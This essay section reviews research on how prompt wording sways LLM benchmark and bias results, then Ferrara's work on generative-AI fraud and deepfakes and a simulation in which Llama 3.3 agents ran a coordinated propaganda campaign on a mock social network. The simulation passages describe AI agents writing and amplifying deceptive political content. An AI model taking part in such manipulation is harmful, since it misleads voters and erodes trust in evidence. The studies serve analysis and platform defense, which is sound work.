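Some of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignores its written reply. Under that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another LLM judged whether the written replies were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

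Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than people thought. This is convincing for average accuracy, but when they had people check the answers to 300 questions, only 73% were answered correctly with all 12 templates or incorrectly with all 12. The answers to the rest switched between right and wrong while the averages barely moved, as in the ISI experiment. Scoring probably doesn't explain most of the changes that Salinas and Morstatter got by adding a greeting or a space either, because they read the model's replies and kept the format fixed.

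In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta tested stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with open ones. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers, and recorded how far accuracy fell under the worst change of each kind. Typos and spacing errors lowered Claude's accuracy by up to 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's by up to 9.3, about as much as the open models lost. Paraphrases lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7, but an LLM wrote them and may have made the questions tidier and easier. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. However, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss from typos and similar errors only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

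Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that among models that score the content of images, the larger members of a family tended to be more sensitive. It also found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 steadier but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady. Training models to follow instructions hasn't solved the problem either. In a review of attempted remedies, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained this way still do worse on valid phrasings that weren't in their training.

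Offering models tips has worked less well than most prompting tricks. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) promised five newer models up to a trillion dollars, or threatened them, and found no meaningful overall effect on hard exam questions. Accuracy on individual questions rose by up to 36 points or fell by up to 35. With 25 runs per question and thousands of comparisons, chance alone could produce some swings of that size, so the overall result is more reliable.

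How much a prompt change alters the answer also depends on the type of question. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, calculated the share of prompt variants that gave a model's most common answer to each question. Across four families of open models, this share averaged 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for questions about opinions and values. Paraphrasing changed answers far less (0.91) than reordering the answer options did (0.41). *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in four models over 262 reworded prompts about what to attend to first, such as a watercolor or a dog out in the rain, though that result covers only the rewordings tested.

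### Bias tests that use one wording

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, and put the question in five equivalent ways. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype, the answer changed at least once. The study also repeated identical requests, a control that the ISI experiment lacked. On a subset, three different wordings changed 10.5% of the answers on average, compared with 6.3% for three identical requests, so much of the instability there was ordinary noise. A model's bias score still varied by 5 to 14 points depending on the wording, although the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

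Sending the same prompt more often doesn't fix this. Suppose a tester measures the gap between two groups with $W$ wordings, chosen at random from the reasonable ones, and sends each $n$ times. If the true gap varies between wordings with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and single runs add noise with variance $\sigma_r^2$, the variance of the average gap is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{Wn}$$

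A larger $n$ shrinks only the second term, so with one wording the first term stays at its full size even after a million runs. Gan and colleagues found the same thing in practice, using 200 responses per model in every audit. When all 200 came from one template, the result differed from the benchmark's full score by 10.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 points when they were spread at random over many templates. The templates also varied the task and the role given to the model, so wording accounts for only part of that difference.

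Rewording a prompt may have little effect on measured bias, because it can raise or lower both groups' scores together and leave the gap between them unchanged. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a large audit, found that patterns of bias generally held up under different prompts. The only way to know is to try several wordings. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) repeated part of its bias test with three other phrasings and confirmed that the original one had not produced the result.

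*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt was obviously a test or obviously about gender. A tester could therefore average over 20 phrasings that all look like a test and still learn little about how a model treats ordinary users.

The ISI job recommendation test avoided that problem by phrasing its prompts as a request for help from a friend, and repeating each request accounted for random variation in the answers. But ChatGPT's wide gap between men and women in recommendations for driving and warehouse work appeared with only two of the three templates. A test using only the third would have found a smaller gap.

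## Generative AI as a tool of deception and manipulation

The bias and prompt tests checked for faults that appear when people use a chatbot in good faith. Emilio Ferrara has also written a series of essays about people who use generative AI to deceive, and in 2025 he joined Luca Luceri and five others in simulating a propaganda campaign run by AI. The essays are based on news reports and earlier research. The simulation produced measurements, but it used programs in place of human voters.

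### A grid of intents and harms

The essay *GenAI Against Humanity* (Ferrara, 2024), first posted in October 2023, starts with a fraud from March 2019. Criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate the head of a German company and defrauded the chief executive of its British subsidiary of $243,000.

Ferrara sorts such misuse in a grid of three intents (deception, propaganda and dishonesty) and four kinds of harm: to a person, to finances and the economy, to the information people rely on, and to society and its infrastructure. Identity theft by impersonation combines deception with harm to a person, while a flood of machine-written fake news meant to sway the public combines propaganda with the manipulation of information. Distinguishing the two helps because they need different defenses. For example, a bank can help prevent impersonation by asking callers for a second proof of identity,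 but this doesn't address fake news.

The intents overlap, though. Ferrara defines deception as misleading people, for instance in scams, and dishonesty as hiding or misrepresenting the truth for gain, so most scams are both. Some of his examples also have little to do with generative AI. JPMorgan Chase bought a college financial aid platform that supposedly had 4.25 million customers and found only 300,000 real ones, but Ferrara himself says the seller had allegedly hired a data scientist to invent the rest. He also cites a test in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, got ChatGPT to write false narratives roughly 80% of the time, but the test doesn't show that anyone would believe them.

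Ferrara proposes proof of identity, authentication of messages, disclaimers, labels on AI content, watermarks (hidden signals in the content) and provenance (a verifiable record of where something came from and how it was changed). He admits that most of these would work only for "complying actors". A propagandist running a downloaded model will not label the output. Provenance depends less on compliance, because a news agency can sign its real photographs even if forgers don't cooperate.

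*Charting the Landscape of Nefarious Uses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrara, June 2024) applies the argument to elections. Ferrara describes four threats: deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), networks of automated accounts, false stories tailored to particular groups, and invented personas. He proposes countering them with disclosure rules, detection software, media education and international cooperation.

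Ferrara's paper is a literature review, and its account of past operations is weaker than its warnings. The operations it lists date from 2014 to 2022, before ChatGPT, and most used simple bots, paid trolls or hacked emails. For several, Ferrara gives the outcome as "influenced public opinion", but it is much easier to show that bots were active than that they changed anyone's mind.

### From single fakes to synthetic reality

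In *The Generative AI Paradox*, posted in January, Ferrara (2026) argues that single fakes are a smaller problem than "synthetic reality", an environment in which content, identities and interactions are machine-made and support one another. He divides synthetic reality into four layers, and a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 involved all of them.

The engineering company Arup lost $25 million after an employee joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues. Fraudsters had fabricated the meeting from publicly available recordings. The faces and voices were the first layer, synthetic content. Their match to particular people the employee trusted was the second, synthetic identity, and the meeting itself was the third, synthetic interaction. The fourth layer is institutions, here the company's payment approval procedure, which failed because the employee took a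 familiar face as authorization. Ferrara thinks the number of fake colleagues mattered as much as their realism, because staging such a consensus once required several accomplices.

People forged evidence long before AI, and Ferrara accepts that. He attributes seven changes to generative AI:

- realistic fakes have become cheap and need no special skill;
- one person can produce thousands of variants and see which works best;
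- anyone can adapt an open model to imitate a particular company or community;
- propagandists can tell each small group a different story, so a correction may never reach the people who saw the falsehood;
- software can carry on the conversation that a scam or a manipulative friendship requires;
- detectors and watermarks are unreliable, and most authentic material has no provenance record;
- guilty people can dismiss real evidence as fake.

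The fifth is new. Ferrara's November 2024 draft, *What Are The Risks of Living in a GenAI Synthetic Reality?*, listed the realism of the fakes instead.

The paradox is that a technology for making believable evidence could leave people with good reason to believe no digital evidence at all. Ferrara doesn't put this in mathematical form, but Bayes' rule shows when he would be right. Suppose a video appears of a politician taking a bribe. Then

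$$\frac{P(\text{bribe}\mid\text{video})}{P(\text{no bribe}\mid\text{video})} = \frac{P(\text{bribe})}{P(\text{no bribe})}\times\frac{P(\text{video}\mid\text{bribe})}{P(\text{video}\mid\text{no bribe})}$$

Suppose a reasonable viewer sees a video of a politician taking a bribe. Beforehand, the viewer thought there was a 10% chance of a bribe, and that a real bribe would have a 50% chance of ending up on video. If an innocent politician has a 0.5% chance of being the target of a fake video like this one, the viewer would now put the probability of a bribe at 92%. If that chance is 25%, the viewer would put it at only 18%, however convincing the video looks.

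So the paradox depends on how often fakes appear, which is only partly a matter of how easy they are to make. Ferrara does not estimate this frequency. His essay analyzes no new data, and he chose his cases to illustrate different mechanisms, so they cannot show how common such deception is. He predicts more reliance on authenticated channels, slower corrections, more work for those who verify evidence, and more false claims that real evidence is fake. These predictions would make good tests if they included numbers and dates.

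In *The Generative AI Paradox*, he also overstates the cost of verification, writing that cheap forgery pushes it "toward infinity". The employee in Hong Kong could have called one of the colleagues on a known number. Ferrara himself recommends this kind of check, along with signed media, measures to slow the viral spread of unverified posts, public education, and legal penalties. Together, these defenses would lead people to trust what came through a secure procedure rather than what looks authentic. A signature helps because it keeps the last probability in the formula low for signed videos, even while unsigned ones lose their value. However, a signature proves only who published something, and the publisher may still be lying, as Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) note in *Industrialized Deception*.

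### A simulated campaign

The ISI experiment tests the third layer, interaction. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a small imitation of the social network X with 50 generative agents. Each agent was a simulated user with a persona and a memory, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model generated its actions and posts. Ten agents were campaigners who had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts in the 2020 US election. Half of these ordinary users were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed it.

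A run lasted 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, re-share, follow others or stay silent. The researchers compared three settings. In the first, the campaigners shared a goal but didn't know who else was working toward it. In the second, they knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also planned together every five rounds. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran each setting three times for the October 2025 preprint and ten times for the version they presented at the Web Conference in 2026.

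The researchers had five hypotheses. As the campaigners knew more about their team, they would (1) form a tighter network, (2) write more similar posts and leave each other friendlier comments, and (3) re-share more of the same material. The campaign would also (4) spread its hashtag further and (5) reach a larger and more varied group of ordinary users.

| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
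|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination among campaigners** | | | |
| Share of re-shares that went to fellow campaigners (1) | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Network density (1) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of posts (2) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Friendliness of comments to each other (2) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared (3) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Spread and effects on other users** | | | |
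| Original posts with the hashtag (4) | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post (5) | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post (5) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Diversity of the audience (5) | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Posts in the average cascade (5) | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

Density is the share of possible links that exist. Ten campaigners can form 10 × 9 = 90 one-way links, so a density of 0.75 means about 68 links and 0.90 means 81. With so few agents, the network is nearly full in every setting, which hides differences. The researchers therefore also ran a simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them campaigners, over 300 rounds. Density was far lower in this larger simulation and rose with each setting, from 0.028 to 0.044 to 0.048, whereas in the smaller one it was highest with known teammates.

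The evidence for coordination is good. Even when they did not know their teammates, the campaigners re-shared more of the same content than ordinary users did (an overlap of 0.27 against 0.11), and the results supported the three coordination hypotheses.

The effects on ordinary users are less clear. They re-shared campaign posts more often but didn't comment more, and the audience became no more diverse. They also didn't adopt the hashtag sooner after first meeting a campaigner, or after fewer exposures. The hashtag percentages appear to cover all posts, including those by the campaigners, whose job was to use it. A cascade, which is a post plus all the re-shares and comments that follow from it, can likewise grow because campaigners re-share each other. In the shared-goal setting, the hashtag percentages also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points, which is more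 than the 12-point rise from 42% to 54%.

The three-run preprint and the ten-run paper report identical figures for hashtags, re-shares, comments and audience diversity. The researchers probably did not update the figures, so the evidence on ordinary users may come from only three runs per setting.

### Knowing one's teammates

The main finding, according to Orlando and colleagues, is that campaigners who knew their teammates coordinated nearly as well as those who also planned together. This can be checked by asking how much of the total gain was already there before any planning:

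$$g = \frac{\text{known teammates} - \text{shared goal}}{\text{joint planning} - \text{shared goal}}$$

$g$ is above 1 for network density, so planning added nothing there. It is about 0.85 for friendly comments, but only 0.38 for the overlap in what campaigners re-shared and about 0.2 for the similarity of their posts. In the 500-agent run, similarity no longer depended on planning, while $g$ for overlap was still about a third. The finding therefore holds well for whom the campaigners interacted with, but less well for what they chose to amplify.

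The agents' explanations suggest how this worked. Several wrote that they were repeating or re-sharing a post because it had already done well with teammates. Copying successful posts can align a group without a plan. However, an LLM's stated reason is also generated text and may not be what produced the action.

The finding also doesn't show that a list of teammates' names is enough to make agents coordinate. The paper's main text says the agents had no "explicit coordination guidelines", but according to its appendix, the instructions in the second setting told them to coordinate actively with the listed teammates. The Washington Times (2026) repeated the mistake, reporting that the agents had coordinated without explicit instructions. Agents in the third setting had the same instruction to coordinate, so the comparison between those two settings is fair, and planning did add little. But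 the improvement over the first setting could come from the names, the instruction or both. A run with the names but without the instruction would show whether the names are enough. Until then, the researchers are guessing when they warn that a platform feature revealing shared aims may be enough to trigger coordination.

*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, an article by Ballon for USC, adds "Without Human Direction" in its headline, but the text explains that a person sets the goal and designates the team. The agents then wrote posts, tracked what succeeded and decided what to re-share without human involvement. This matters because a troll farm has to pay people to do that work. Luceri told Ballon that such campaigns are "already technically possible", and the simulation is reasonable evidence for that limited claim. Smaller models often failed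 to write usable campaign material, but Llama 3.3 is free to download and newer models are much more capable.

The simulation by Orlando and colleagues is much weaker evidence about voters. The same model played the campaigners and their audience, so it may have re-shared the kind of post it tends to write. One account in five belonged to the campaign, a larger share than in real operations, and no moderator suspended anyone. An agent could also use the hashtag without agreeing with it. Orlando and colleagues say that their results compare the settings and do not estimate real-world impact. A bigger simulation doesn't remove this limit. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents and compared each campaign with a matching run that had no campaigners, but they also write that their measure does not estimate real-world persuasion.

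The simulation may be more useful for defense. The ISI researchers advise platforms to look at how accounts behave together, because the campaigners wrote each post anew but their re-sharing was unusually similar. However, these agents were not trying to hide, and real ones could vary their timing and targets. Luceri also pointed out that removing fake accounts lowers the number of active users a platform reports, which gives it a reason not to search for them thoroughly.

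### Are the fears overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that there is already more misinformation than anyone can read, and that most people see little of it because demand limits its spread. Better fakes add little when crude ones satisfy the people who want them, and there is little evidence that tailored messages persuade much better. If they are right, the first four of Ferrara's seven changes matter less than he thinks.

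Some of the best evidence for their view appears in an article that warns of the opposite, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The article describes the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016, one of the operations on Ferrara's list. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

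Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian campaign depended on people, who are slow and expensive, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. Swarms of AI agents could work around the clock, join communities and learn from every response, and LLMs have already shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. This is a fair answer to the point about cost but only a partial answer to the point about demand, because a campaign gains little if it reaches the same 1% with a hundred times as many posts. The ISI simulation offers some evidence of this pattern, since re-shares increased but the audience was no more diverse. Agents that spend months making friends in a community might do better, but Schroeder and colleagues present this as a conditional risk and have not observed it.

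Real campaigns have used AI more openly than either side expected. Deepfakes circulated in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and before the New Hampshire primary, automated calls using a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting. AI has also spread to paid advertising. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by September 4, 2026, with just under $80 million spent on them, and called this an undercount. Its first count, in May, had found 33. Ferrara was right that AI would enter election campaigns, though the covert networks he warned about are much harder to count than paid ads.

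Spending doesn't measure persuasion, and not every use of AI in a campaign is deceptive. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in February that uses across the country ranged from animated satire to sophisticated deepfakes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that the ads hurt the candidates who run them because Americans distrust AI. The political scientist Ernesto Calvo told The Texas Tribune that AI videos will in the long run make voters care less about accuracy. His prediction is close to Ferrara's paradox, and one election cannot confirm it.

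Loth and colleagues cite research in which disclosing AI authorship generally lowered trust, which gives campaigns a motive to hide their use of AI. But unlike an anonymous network of agents, a campaign that buys advertising can be identified and located, so a labeling law could force it to disclose that use.
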